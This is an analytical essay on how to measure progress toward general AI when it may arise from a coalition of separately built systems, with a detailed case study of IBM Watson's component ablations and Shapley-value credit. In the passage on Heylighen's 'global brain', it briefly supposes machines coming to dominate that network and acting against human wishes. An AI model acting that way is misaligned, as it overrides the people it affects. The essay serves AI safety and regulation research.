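# Measuring progress toward superintelligence when the first general AI may be a coalition of separately developed systems

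## The problem and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do. A chess engine does not qualify, but a program that could keep a company's accounts, draft its contracts and then learn a profession nobody had trained it for might. Researchers define AGI differently. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, require human-level performance or better in a wide variety of domains, including new ones, and admit that their sharp split between narrow AI and AGI is a simplification. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper from Google DeepMind, require that an AGI be able to do any task that people routinely perform. This is stricter, because a system that could do most of those tasks but not all of them would not qualify.

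Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. For example, a superintelligent machine would do better physics than any physicist and negotiate better than any diplomat.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that most methods for making such systems safe assume one powerful system from one developer. But general ability might first appear in a group of separately developed systems, none of which is general. It would then be hard to tell how close the group is to AGI, which lines of research it depends on, and what a law about that research should name. Four more terms help describe this problem.

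A component is a model, program or tool that does part of a larger system's work and could be developed on its own, such as the speech recogniser in a voice assistant. A research programme is a sustained line of work, by one or more groups, that produces a kind of component or method. One example is the speech-understanding work that DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded at several laboratories in the 1970s. A coalition is a set of separately developed AI systems working together, whose joint ability exceeds that of any member. A language model from one company and a theorem prover from a university form a coalition if together they can prove results that neither could prove alone.

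An orchestrator is the program or model that splits a task, assigns the parts to components and combines the results. Tomašev and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a financial report that no single agent could produce. The orchestrator sends one agent to search for market news and company filings. A second agent, built for parsing documents, extracts revenue and net income from the filings, and a third, which can run code, works out the trends. The orchestrator then writes the summary.

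### The argument in four steps

1. General ability may first appear in a coalition, none of whose members is an AGI.
2. The components that such a coalition cannot do without may come from research programmes that do not aim at AGI.
3. Progress in any one of those programmes is then a poor guide to how far off the whole is.
4. A rule aimed at "AGI research" may therefore miss the work that matters, or restrict a great deal of work that does not.

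Here, "may" means only that these things are possible, which hardly anyone would deny. The more interesting questions are how likely they are and what could change a reader's mind.

If a coalition beat each of its members on one benchmark, that would weakly support the claim that the first general AI will be a coalition. The support would be much stronger if the coalition beat them across many unrelated fields, and also beat the best single system of its day at a similar cost. The comparison with outside systems is needed because a group can outperform every member and still lose to a single model that somebody else trained. The claim would be weaker if developers kept producing single systems that matched each new coalition within months, since no coalition would then hold its lead long enough to become general. It would also be weaker if nearly all of a coalition's ability came from one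 member.

Removal experiments can help identify which components a system needs and where they came from. If engineers remove a part from a working system and performance collapses, the part mattered, and researchers can check its history to see whether its makers were trying to build general intelligence. But if a general-purpose model can replace the part with little loss, the programme that produced it was convenient rather than necessary. Even if the first general AI is not a coalition, its necessary components could still come from people who weren't trying to build general intelligence, because a single trained network also rests on earlier work by people with other aims.

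The claim about distance depends on how the parts combine. Suppose the whole needs *n* components, and component *i* is good enough once its quality *x*ᵢ reaches some threshold *t*ᵢ. The whole works only when *x*ᵢ ≥ *t*ᵢ for every *i*, and an observer of one programme sees only one of the *x*'s. Say there are five components, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of being ready within ten years. The chance that all five will be ready is 0.8⁵, about 33 per cent. News that one of them has arrived raises it to 0.8⁴, about 41 per cent, which is a modest change. But if the other four were already in place, the same news would mean that the whole had arrived. (The numbers are made up; only the shape matters.)

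Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a similar trap in the automation of AI research. Halving the human share of the work can at most double its speed, which looks harmless, but they estimate that cutting the share from half to one per cent makes the work ninety-nine times faster. On the simplest reading, where the human part is the only bottleneck, the gain is fifty times, which is still far more than the earlier doubling.

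The weak assumption in the five-component example is that the components improve independently. If one advance improves all of them at once, or if a strong component can substitute for a weak one, then a single programme becomes a decent gauge of the whole. The more closely the components' improvements are correlated, the weaker the claim about distance becomes.

Earlier work gives the claim about rules some support. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, whose work Sotala and Yampolskiy survey, hold that no clear line divides narrow AI from AGI and that attempts to set criteria for one have failed. Review boards would need such a line to vet research for its bearing on AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy also concede that nobody knows which kinds of progress to speed up and which to slow down. They give the example of communications infrastructure, a field not specifically concerned with AGI. Improving it might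 let a dangerous system reach more machines, or might make networks harder to attack.

Still, the argument is much stronger against rules that select research by topic or declared purpose than against some others. A regulator would not need to know in advance which component mattered if the rule applied to the assembled system and its abilities, or if the regulator controlled a scarce resource that every plausible route required. Such a resource may not exist, but evidence that it does would be the best reason to reject the pessimistic conclusion about regulation while accepting the steps that lead to it.

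### Three kinds of composite system

The financial-report example leaves out who made the agents. They could be modules that one team wrote for the purpose, copies of one model with different tools, or products of four companies that a bank's software department connected. People call all of these "modular" and "multi-agent", but the argument applies much more to some than to others.

When one team builds the modules, it chooses how they will communicate and can test the whole system before anyone else uses it. IBM's Watson, the question-answering system that played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, mostly fits this case. The components may still depend heavily on outside research, so the claim about where necessary components come from can hold. But one organisation knows what it is assembling, and a regulator knows whom to ask. Tomašev and colleagues make much the same distinction. Developers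 who set out to build a modular AGI could in principle design safeguards into it, so they worry more about general ability that emerges unplanned.

Copies of one model working in parallel can divide up a long job or try many approaches at once, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that their shared origin may reduce conflicts of aim within the group. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that minds able to copy themselves and communicate perfectly might be better understood as parts of a whole than as separate individuals. Copies do not have independent origins, so they start with the same knowledge and blind spots, although different tools and instructions can push them into different specialities. Everything they can do traces back to one training effort and the software around it, so tests of that model, or a law that names it, at least apply to the right system. A thousand copies may be far more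 capable than one, and tests of one copy may badly understate what the group can do, but this problem can arise with a single research programme.

A coalition in the full sense consists of systems that different developers built separately and that someone later joined. It can form without any developer seeing or testing the whole, and each developer could truthfully report that its own product is nowhere near general. Tomašev and colleagues call general ability that arises in a network of such limited agents "patchwork AGI", and they warn that people might not recognise it straight away.

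Real systems will blur these categories. A company may run many copies of its own model and also connect them to a search engine and a database from elsewhere. Whether that counts as a coalition depends on how much the outside parts contribute and whether they are AI systems or ordinary software.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Computer scientists have been building intelligence out of parts since the 1950s, mostly within a single team. Oliver Selfridge of MIT presented Pandemonium, a design for machines that learn to recognise patterns, at a symposium in November 1958, and the proceedings were printed the following year (History of Information, *Selfridge's Model for Learning and Adaptation to a Complex Environment*). The design has four levels of small programs, which Selfridge called demons. The bottom level stores the data and passes it upward, and the second performs computations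 on it. At the third level, each "cognitive demon" weighs the results and emits a signal, its "shriek". A decision demon at the top selects the loudest. In *Pandemonium*, Selfridge (1959) defended the design partly on the practical ground that engineers can modify nearly independent modules more easily than a machine whose parts all interact at once.

Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system that Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s with DARPA money, tested the principle in practice. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a set of independent programs, called knowledge sources, that each did one job, such as classifying sounds, proposing words or parsing phrases. They communicated through a shared database called the blackboard. A knowledge source became eligible to run when a hypothesis it could use appeared there. A scheduler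 decided which source ran next, and that source wrote its own hypotheses back to the blackboard with credibility ratings. Because the sources interacted only through the blackboard, a phonetician could write one and a linguist another without either understanding the other's program.

The scheduler was an early orchestrator. In one experiment, Erman and colleagues compared a plain cycle, which ran every applicable source in no particular order, with their own scheduler, which pursued the most promising hypotheses first. The scheduler cut the word-for-word error rate from 48 to 29 per cent and took less than half the processing time. This large gain came from better coordination, so someone who tracked only the quality of the components would have missed it. The result modestly supports the claim about distance.

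The same project also produced evidence against modular design. HARPY, another Carnegie Mellon system, combined grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation in a single compiled network of 15,000 nodes that represented every permitted utterance. A fairly simple search then found the path that best fitted the sound. HARPY was faster and more accurate than Hearsay-II on the same tasks and test data, and it was the only system in the DARPA project that clearly met the agency's targets.

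Erman and colleagues offer three explanations for Hearsay-II's defeat, two of which have little to do with modularity as such. HARPY had better rules for how sounds change where words meet, which Hearsay-II could have adopted, and its builders had debugged it far more thoroughly. The third explanation is more fundamental. HARPY's compiled knowledge ran so efficiently that the system could consider more possibilities and was less likely to discard the right one. Erman and colleagues also expected HARPY's design to work less well on tasks that needed more complex kinds of knowledge. They concluded that a flexible assembly of modules is worthwhile while nobody has an adequate algorithm for the job, and that once someone finds one, compiling it may work as well or better. If that is right, modular systems might often arrive first and be overtaken later. Hearsay-II did not have an early lead in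 this contest, though, which counts somewhat against the idea that composites come first. This evidence is limited because the contest covered one task with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, and the two systems shared the programs that cut the speech signal into segments.

Marvin Minsky, also of MIT, turned the idea into a theory of the mind in *The Society of Mind*. In the *Prologue*, he proposes that a mind consists of many small, mindless processes, or agents, and that intelligence arises when they join in the right kinds of societies. These agents are far simpler than the members of a modern coalition, which may be impressive systems on their own. The book gives a reason to think that general ability can come from parts that lack it. Separately developed parts might not fit together, however, since the agents of a human mind evolved and grew up in one body.

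Francis Heylighen extended the argument from the parts of one mind to the whole of society. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he considers it extremely unlikely that a stand-alone computer will become superintelligent, because the distributed intelligence of many minds always outmatches individuals. He expects superintelligence to come from systems that integrate and improve the "global brain", the collective intelligence of everyone on Earth. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that an AGI could itself be spread across many places, that the distinction between an individual and a community might mean little for AGIs, and that machines might come to make up most of the global brain and act against the wishes of the rest. This is a fair answer to anyone who finds Heylighen's view reassuring, but it does not settle whether a single system or a network would become superintelligent first.

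Heylighen's version also raises a problem of definition because it includes people. If human members count, one could argue that large organisations became superintelligent long ago. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, an early essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, allows that a superintelligence might be "an ensemble of networked computers" but excludes companies and the scientific community, even though they perform tasks that no individual can.

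Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster (EA Forum, *Speed superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. This third form overlaps with a coalition, but a million copies of one model could be a collective superintelligence without being a coalition, because they were not developed separately. A coalition could also reach ordinary human generality and still fall well short of superintelligence.

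*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, compares the strengths of the three forms. Bostrom says they differ in "direct reach", the tasks each handles well now, but share the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others. Collectives do best on work that divides into parallel pieces. Ten people looking for one fact on the internet will find it only a little sooner than one person would, while one person running at ten times the speed will find it ten times sooner. A collective's members also have to spend effort communicating. The guide concludes that a comparable speed intelligence could probably do anything a collective could, at least as well.

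It then raises the exception that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, and so can out-think any one member. The guide sets this aside because a single fast system could use varied approaches at different times. That is true only if someone has already built all that variety into one system. Until then, variety is the main advantage a coalition of separately developed systems has over a larger number of copies of one system.

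## IBM's Watson and what makes a component pivotal

Ferrucci (2013), who led IBM's Watson project, recalls watching the machine beat two human champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, at *Jeopardy!* on 14 January 2011, after almost four years of work. The match took place at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown, New York, and aired a month later.

Watson combined more than a hundred techniques for handling language, none of which could have played Jeopardy! alone. The techniques differed in method and origin, so Watson offers some evidence about the value of variety. IBM's researchers also removed parts from the finished system and published the results, so readers can examine which parts mattered.

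*Jeopardy!* contestants race to press a buzzer, and a wrong answer loses as much money as a right one earns. A player therefore needs to judge how likely an answer is to be right before offering it. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) studied nearly 2,000 past games. Winners typically answered 40 to 50 per cent of the clues and got 85 to 95 per cent of those right. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62 per cent of the clues on average and got 92 per cent of those right. The team estimated that a computer would need to answer about 70 per cent of the clues, with more than 80 per cent of those right, in roughly three seconds or less each.

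A player's precision is the share of attempted clues it gets right. Its accuracy is its precision when it attempts every clue, so a machine with modest accuracy can still have high precision if it skips the clues it would probably get wrong.

### One clue from start to finish

Watson's design, which IBM called DeepQA, handled a clue in six stages. Ferrucci and colleagues use the example clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974," whose answer is Richard Nixon.

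Watson first analyzed the clue. Several parsers worked out the grammar, and other programs identified names, relations, puns and puzzles. One program looked for the clue's focus, the part that the answer can replace to make a complete statement. Here the focus is "He", because "Nixon was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" makes sense by itself. Another program looked for a word that gives the type of answer, such as "maneuver" in a clue about castling in chess. "He" shows little more than that the answer is probably a man. Ferrucci and colleagues found 2,500 explicit types in a sample of 20,000 clues, and rules for the 200 most common types would have covered less than half of the sample.

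DeepQA had to split some clues at this stage. One clue called for the northernmost of the four countries with which the US had no diplomatic relations. DeepQA could first identify the four countries (the team listed Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea), then put their names into the clue and run the whole system again.

The second stage generated candidate answers. Watson sent several queries to more than one search engine, looked up names from the clue in databases, and extracted titles and names from the results. It had no access to the web during play, so it relied on stored encyclopedias, newswire articles, literary works and similar sources. The search produced several hundred candidates. For about 85 per cent of clues, the right answer was among the top 250. If it was not, later stages could not recover it.

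A filter then ran some tests that took little computation and sent about 100 candidates on to detailed scoring. The rest went straight to the final ranking.

In the fourth stage, Watson gathered evidence for each remaining candidate by searching again with the candidate's name added to the query. For Nixon, one result was the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 programs called scorers rated the evidence. One counted the words that the passage shared with the clue and gave rare words more weight. Another measured the longest similar stretches in the two texts, which here included the date. Gerald Ford did almost as well as Nixon on both measures because the sentence contains both names. A third scorer compared the logical structure of the clue with that of the passage. Ford scored lower on this one because the correct answer to the clue is the person who received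 the pardon, and in the passage that is Nixon.

Some scorers had narrower jobs, such as checking dates. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes. The date scorer ruled out Thoreau because he was born in 1817.

The fifth stage merged duplicates and ranked what was left. "J.F.K." and "John F. Kennedy" should count as one answer with pooled evidence, for example. Gondek, Lally and colleagues, in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, explain how Watson turned hundreds of scores into one. It used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, which gives each candidate a confidence between 0 and 1:

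confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + … + β*ₘxₘ*))

Each *x* is a score for the candidate, and each β is a weight that the system learned from old clues with known answers. IBM trained it on about 25,000 clues, which yielded 5.7 million clue-candidate pairs with 550 scores each. The calculation ran in seven phases, with early phases cutting the list to 100 candidates and later ones re-ranking the top five, because a score that is useless for sorting a long list may still separate two good answers. The team also tried neural networks, decision trees and several other methods, but logistic regression consistently did better.

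The last stage was the decision to buzz, which depended on the confidence of the top answer and on the state of the game.

### Where the parts came from

Many of Watson's parts were older than the project, and some came from unrelated fields. The scorer that looked for similar stretches of text used the Smith-Waterman algorithm, published in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* in 1981 as a way to find common subsequences in molecules. The deep parser was based on Slot Grammar, a theory of grammar that Michael McCord, later a member of the Watson team, had described by 1990. Lucene and Indri, two of the search engines, were open-source software. For structured knowledge, the team used public resources such as WordNet, a lexical database of English, and DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia.

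IBM also had an earlier question-answering system, PIQUANT. Four people had worked on it for six years, with partial funding from a US government programme and help from outside teams and universities. It ranked among the top three to five systems in the question-answering tests at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations. Carnegie Mellon University contributed OpenEphyra, an open-source system designed for the same tests. Other university partners included the University of Massachusetts, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Texas and the University of Trento.

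Neither this work nor Watson was aimed at AGI. That is consistent with the idea that a general system could be built on research with other goals, but it is weak evidence because Watson was not a general system. The molecular-biology algorithm, though a memorable example, was one of more than 50 scorers, and the removal tests suggest that Watson could have worked without it.

Outsiders supplied ideas, data, search engines and some of Watson's components, but one IBM team combined them. *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) reports that this team of about two dozen researchers wrote over 500,000 lines of Java code, divided into more than 130 component projects. Because IBM decided what went in, tested the whole and owned the result, Watson was one team's modular system rather than a coalition.

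### From 13 per cent to championship level

The team first spent four weeks adapting PIQUANT to *Jeopardy!* and testing it on 500 clues. It got 13 per cent right. (Ferrucci gave the figure as 14 per cent in a later talk, according to the Computing Community Consortium (2011).) PIQUANT's confidence scores were also unreliable, with a precision of only 47 per cent on the 5 per cent of clues where its confidence was highest. OpenEphyra, with minimal adaptation, scored below 15 per cent. Both were good systems by the standards of their field. PIQUANT's accuracy in the TREC evaluations was around 33 per cent, and OpenEphyra had answered 45 per cent of one year's TREC questions using live web search.

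A simpler baseline that relied entirely on text search covered more clues than one that looked up answers in databases, but its confidence scores were almost unrelated to whether its answers were right. The database system's confidence was better informed when it recognised the names in a clue, but it recognised them too rarely. This was an early sign that combining the two approaches might help.

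The researchers next tried to improve the system by adding algorithms from the published literature to a conventional pipeline, but many months of this had almost no effect on the results. Ferrucci and colleagues report that they struggled to reproduce published results in a different system. They eventually overhauled nearly everything, including the architecture, the measures of success and the way they worked, and moved from private offices into a shared "war room".

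The first full version of DeepQA was running by the end of 2007. *AdaptWatson* (Ferrucci and Brown, 2012) describes its performance as poor, but researchers could now plug in a new algorithm and see how it changed the final answers. Precision on the 70 per cent of clues where the system was most confident reached about 70 per cent by the end of 2008 and about 85 per cent by the time of *Building Watson* in 2010, which met the team's target. The 2010 version won 64 per cent of its practice games against former contestants. The final system correctly answered 71.1 per cent of 3,508 clues that the team had never seen.

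Early versions of Watson were also slow, taking two hours to answer one question on a single processor. The team cut this to between three and five seconds by spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores.

Much of the progress came from a strict routine. The researchers sorted Watson's mistakes into classes and estimated how much the overall score would rise if they solved each class. They skipped classes that offered little gain. Brown and colleagues give the example of a clue about *Ivanhoe* containing both "his" and "her", where Watson could not tell which word stood for the answer. A count found such clues to be extremely rare, even though the problem had looked common in language, so nobody fixed it. When the possible gain was large, researchers wrote an algorithm and kept it only if it improved the final answers. They ran more than 5,500 experiments in the first three years, averaging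 2,000 hours of processor time each, and over 7,000 by the end.

This record gives some support to the claim that progress in a single research field is a poor guide to how far off the whole system is. In 2006, anyone following question answering through the TREC evaluations would have seen years of work on systems that could barely play *Jeopardy!* at all. Four years later a machine was beating champions, with no comparable jump in parsing or search beforehand. But from 2008 onwards, the people who could test the whole system could measure its progress well. Ferrucci and colleagues describe that progress, after some early jumps, as "incremental but steady", with a slowdown near the end when only hard or highly specialised problems remained.

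### What happened when engineers removed parts

Brown and colleagues ran many ablation tests on Watson, in which they removed parts of the system. Watson got 71.1 per cent of clues right with all 50 evidence scorers. Without any of them, it had to rank candidates using only information from earlier stages and got 50.0 per cent right, so the scorers together added 21.1 percentage points.

Yet no individual scorer seemed to matter much. Removing any one of them never lowered performance by a full percentage point, and the effect was rarely large enough to distinguish from chance. Brown and colleagues compare Watson to a suspension bridge that does not depend on any single cable.

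This is only weak evidence that the scorers could replace one another. If the 50 scorers had contributed equally and without overlap, each would have added about 0.42 points, but a test set of a few thousand clues can usually detect only differences of 0.5 points or more. The tests would therefore have shown almost no effect from a typical scorer even if no other scorer could replace it.

Removing groups of scorers gives better evidence of overlap. Sixteen of the scorers checked whether a candidate was the right type of thing, such as a city when the clue asked for one. Watson lost nearly 5 points when the engineers removed all 16. Putting back only the most effective one recovered about 3 of those points, so the other fifteen together added about 2 more. Removing that same scorer from the complete system lowered the result by less than 1 point, because the other fifteen compensated for its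 absence.

The team also built a stripped-down Watson with the full search machinery but only one scorer. Many components that had no visible effect in the complete system added between 2 and 5 points to this simpler one. Gains of that size could not have added up across 50 scorers, since even 2 points each would total 100.

A component's measured value also depends on the test questions. A scorer that used geographical knowledge added 1.9 points on the questions to which it applied, but far less on a random sample. A component can decide the answer to one clue and still barely change an average over thousands. In the Nixon example, the scorer that compared logical structures was the one that separated Nixon from Ford on the evidence of that passage.

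Watson's researchers added an algorithm only when it improved the results at the time, but by the end no scorer was worth a full point. At least some of them had presumably become less valuable as the team added others. Ferrucci and colleagues observed that an algorithm's effect on the whole system changed with the addition of techniques that overlapped with it.

### Two measures of a component's importance

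The Watson tests gave different answers depending on what else was in the system, and a little mathematics makes it clearer why. Let *N* be the full set of components, and let *v*(*S*) be the ability of a system that has only the components in a set *S*. Removing component *i* from the full system then costs

*v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*).

Whether a component is pivotal also depends on the level of ability, *t*, that the system has to reach. A component is pivotal if the full system reaches *t* and engineers who lose that component cannot get back to *t* with any available substitute. If *t* were 71 per cent accuracy on the 3,508 clues, a scorer worth 0.2 points would be pivotal, because the full Watson cleared that level by 0.1 points. If *t* were 60 per cent, Watson could lose all 16 of its answer-type scorers and still reach it.

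Measuring a component's importance by the ability lost when it is removed can count the same ability more than once. Suppose a system needs three components, A, B and C, and has an ability of 1 if it works and 0 if it does not. Removing any one component lowers the system's ability by 1, so the three losses add up to 3, although the whole system's ability is only 1.

Now suppose that the system needs A together with either B or C. Removing A still causes a loss of 1. Removing only B or only C causes no loss, because the other can replace it. Someone who relied on these figures might conclude that B and C were both useless and remove them both, and the system would stop working.

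The Shapley value avoids this mistake. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. A component's Shapley value is the average amount that ability rises when it is added, taken over every possible order of assembling the system one component at a time. With three components there are six orders, and in each of them the addition of exactly one component makes the system work.

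| Order of assembly | Completes the system if it needs A, B and C | Completes the system if it needs A with B or C |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C | B |
| A, C, B | B | C |
| B, A, C | C | A |
| B, C, A | A | A |
| C, A, B | B | A |
| C, B, A | A | A |

When the system needs all three, each of them completes it in two orders out of six, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. When it needs A with either B or C, component A completes it in four orders and has a value of 2/3, while B and C have 1/6 each. The values always add up to the ability that the whole set has over an empty one. In general, for *n* components,

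φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of components in *S*. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*. The second is what *i* adds when it joins them.

Two components are complements if having one makes the other more valuable, as with A and B in the example where A needs a partner. They are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, as with B and C. Removal tests count the joint gain from complements more than once and can miss the gain from substitutes altogether.

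The Shapley value is a way to share out credit, so it isn't the better measure for every purpose. To predict the effect of stopping research on B, the right measure is how much ability the system loses when B is removed. That loss is zero as long as C is available, even though B's Shapley value is 1/6. A ban on a particular line of research could therefore change very little if the component it targets has plenty of substitutes.

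### Which parts of Watson were pivotal?

With everything else in Watson held fixed, the 50 scorers' Shapley values must add up to 21.1 points, an average of 0.42 each. Nobody has published the individual values. An exact calculation would need results for every combination of scorers, more than a million billion in all. Sampling a few hundred random orders of adding the scorers would give estimates, but measuring differences this small would require very large test sets.

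Brown and colleagues measured enough to show the pattern for the best answer-type scorer. It added about 3 points when it joined before the rest of its group and less than 1 point when it joined last. Much like B in the example, it was valuable but had close substitutes.

Other parts were harder to replace. Watson could not rank an answer that the search stage had never found, however good its scorers were, so search and scoring were complements. But the search stage used several engines and many kinds of query, any one of which may have been dispensable. McCord, Murdock and Boguraev report in *Deep parsing in Watson* that components in every stage of the system used the deep parser's output. Removing the parser would therefore have disabled or weakened many components at once, an effect that tests removing one scorer at a time cannot measure. Another parser might have done the job, but only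 a replacement test could settle that.

Removing some components stops the whole system. Watson needed something to merge and rank its candidate answers, so instead of removing the merging stage, Brown and colleagues compared it with a very simple version, which lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. This is a better test of whether a component is pivotal than removal, because it shows how well the system could do with the next best alternative.

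Gondek and colleagues put the difference at 4.5 points and break it down by step, starting from a single round of logistic regression. Putting the scores on a common scale made a small difference that could have been due to chance. Most scorers produce no score for most clues, and a better way to fill in the missing scores added 2.4 points. The full set of phases added another 1.6.

The improved merging stage also raised precision by 5.9 points on the 70 per cent of clues where confidence was highest. Watson's precision on that measure was about 85 per cent in 2010, so without the improvement it might have been roughly 79 per cent, just short of the 80 per cent that the team thought a contender needed. The calculation is rough because the two figures may come from different versions of the system, but it suggests that a fairly mundane improvement in how Watson combined its scores might have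 been enough to make it a contender.

Hardware is another difficult case, because whether it is pivotal depends on what *v* measures. The accuracy tests set no time limit, so Watson would have been just as accurate on a single slow processor. In the studio, it would have taken two hours to produce each answer and scored nothing.

### How far Watson was from general ability

Watson was less general than the wide range of subjects on *Jeopardy!* can make it look. It gave short answers to written clues. IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues that used pictures, sound or video, and clues that required the host to explain special rules. Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledged that the challenge did not address every aspect of question answering, let alone of intelligence.

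In mid-2008, DeepQA could answer more than half of *Jeopardy!* clues but only about 35 per cent of TREC questions, even though the tasks were similar and the TREC questions were simpler in form. IBM and Carnegie Mellon then spent a few weeks adding components from PIQUANT and OpenEphyra that their developers had tuned for TREC. They also retrained the ranking stage on TREC questions. Accuracy on TREC rose above 60 per cent, while PIQUANT and OpenEphyra had each scored below 50 per cent on their own. By 2010, DeepQA scored 51 per cent on TREC before adaptation and 67 per cent after it.

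This experiment is the closest Watson came to being a coalition. The project combined parts from systems that separate teams had built, and the result beat each of those systems on the task they were designed for. The retraining accounts for some of the gain, though, and the experiment does not show how much.

IBM later tried to turn Watson into a medical business, with disappointing results. In 2022 it sold the data and analytics side of its Watson Health division to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm. A product can fail because of its price, its marketing or the way hospitals work, so the results are poor evidence about the technology. But Ferrucci and Brown had already warned that moving Watson to a new field would require inventing new techniques, and that developing general algorithms would be very hard or even impossible without plenty of example questions with known answers.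 *Jeopardy!* had supplied tens of thousands of old clues, nearly all with one agreed answer, but medical cases are rarely so clear-cut.

### Was integration the pivotal research programme?

If no scorer was decisive, the work of combining them may have been. Ferrucci and colleagues say that how they combined the techniques was far more important than any particular technique. They had reason to favor this view, since the combination was their own main contribution, but several pieces of evidence support it.

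The months of failure in 2007 are probably the best evidence that good components were not enough. The researchers had PIQUANT and a large published literature, but adding one algorithm after another achieved very little. Results improved dramatically after they changed the architecture and the way they tested new parts.

Outsiders also found the result hard to reproduce. *Explaining Watson Polymath Style*, a 2015 paper, notes that IBM had described Watson's algorithms and architecture in a dozen journal papers, yet four years after the match its authors knew of no other system with a champion's accuracy. Descriptions of the parts were public, but the experience of making them work together was not available in the same way.

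Both facts have other explanations. IBM's researchers kept writing new components after 2007, so the parts improved along with the architecture. They also had more computing power than most university groups, and a large team that worked on one problem for years. Few laboratories would want to copy Watson, since they would be spending that much money to win a quiz that a machine had already won. Trained networks have since replaced modular language systems like Watson, which removed most of the remaining reason to try.

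The merging test replaced only the final stage of the software, so it didn't measure the value of integration in the wider sense, which includes the choice of architecture, the thousands of experiments and the decisions about what to leave out. A very simple merging stage lost only 4.4 points, but it still received scores in a common format from components that researchers had spent years selecting for how well they worked together.

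This is also a problem for *v*(*S*), which treats ability as a property of a set of parts, even though the same parts can do badly when one team integrates them and well when another does. One fix is to count integration as a component. Suppose a system needs an integrator and any one of *m* interchangeable parts. The integrator completes the system in every order except those in which it arrives first, so its Shapley value is *m*/(*m* + 1). With two parts that is 2/3, the same as A's value in the earlier example. With 50 parts it is about 98 per cent, and each part gets about 0.04 per cent.

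These figures exaggerate integration's share of the credit, because Watson's scorers were not fully interchangeable. They do show why, as the number of alternative parts grows, more credit goes to whatever has no substitute. But the same arithmetic would also give electricity 98 per cent of the credit, so integration was pivotal only if it was scarce, meaning that other competent engineers could not easily have supplied it.

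The best available comparison on that point is a small thesis project at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, in which Gallagher built what he believed to be the first open-source counterpart to Watson. Its top-ranked answer was right for 41 per cent of *Jeopardy!* questions, compared with 13 per cent for PIQUANT's first attempt and 71.1 per cent for Watson, although the three systems faced different sets of questions. A student with public tools could evidently supply much of the integration once IBM had shown what to build. Finding out whether the remaining gap came from IBM's skill in combining parts, its better components or simply more work would require an experiment in which several teams started with the same parts.

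## Language models: which earlier research proved decisive

Watson used more than a hundred techniques because no single program of its day could parse a clue, recall the relevant facts and put an answer into words. A language model can now do all three with one trained network. Language models are therefore the strongest counterexample to the idea that general AI will be assembled from separately built parts.

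### From pipelines to a single network

For decades, most software that processed language was a pipeline. One program split a text into words, a tagger marked each word as a noun, verb and so on, a parser worked out the grammar, and further programs used the parse to extract facts or answer questions. Machine translation had its own pipeline, typically a table of phrases with their likely translations, a model that scored how fluent the output was, and a search program that combined the two. Specialists built and tested each stage separately. Mistakes in one stage caused mistakes in later ones, since a parser given a wrong tag was likely to produce a wrong parse.

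A language model learns a single task, which is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. For a text of *T* tokens, training lowers the loss

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁),

which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Nobody tells the network what a noun is. But anything that predicts the word after "The keys to the cabinet" does better if it treats "keys" as the subject and expects a plural verb, which used to be the parser's job. If an English sentence is followed by "In French:", good prediction requires translation. A large enough network, trained on enough text, therefore acquires much of what the taggers, parsers and translators did, and users can call on any of it by typing a request.

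*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best-known general argument for expecting this. Sutton held that methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies researchers, but progress then levels off and an approach based on search or learning overtakes it. His examples include chess, where massive search defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game, and Go, where much the same happened twenty years later.

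Sutton also cites the DARPA speech competition in which HARPY beat Hearsay-II. He describes it as a victory for statistical methods over human knowledge, but this slightly oversimplifies the result, because HARPY won partly because of better hand-made rules. The later history of speech recognition, in which learned statistics and then deep learning took over, supports his argument much more clearly.

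The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work. People still designed each network's architecture, built the training sets and chose the training methods. Image classifiers, for example, had a built-in structure that allowed for an object appearing anywhere in the picture. Brooks also thought the approach was unsustainable because only very large companies could pay for it.

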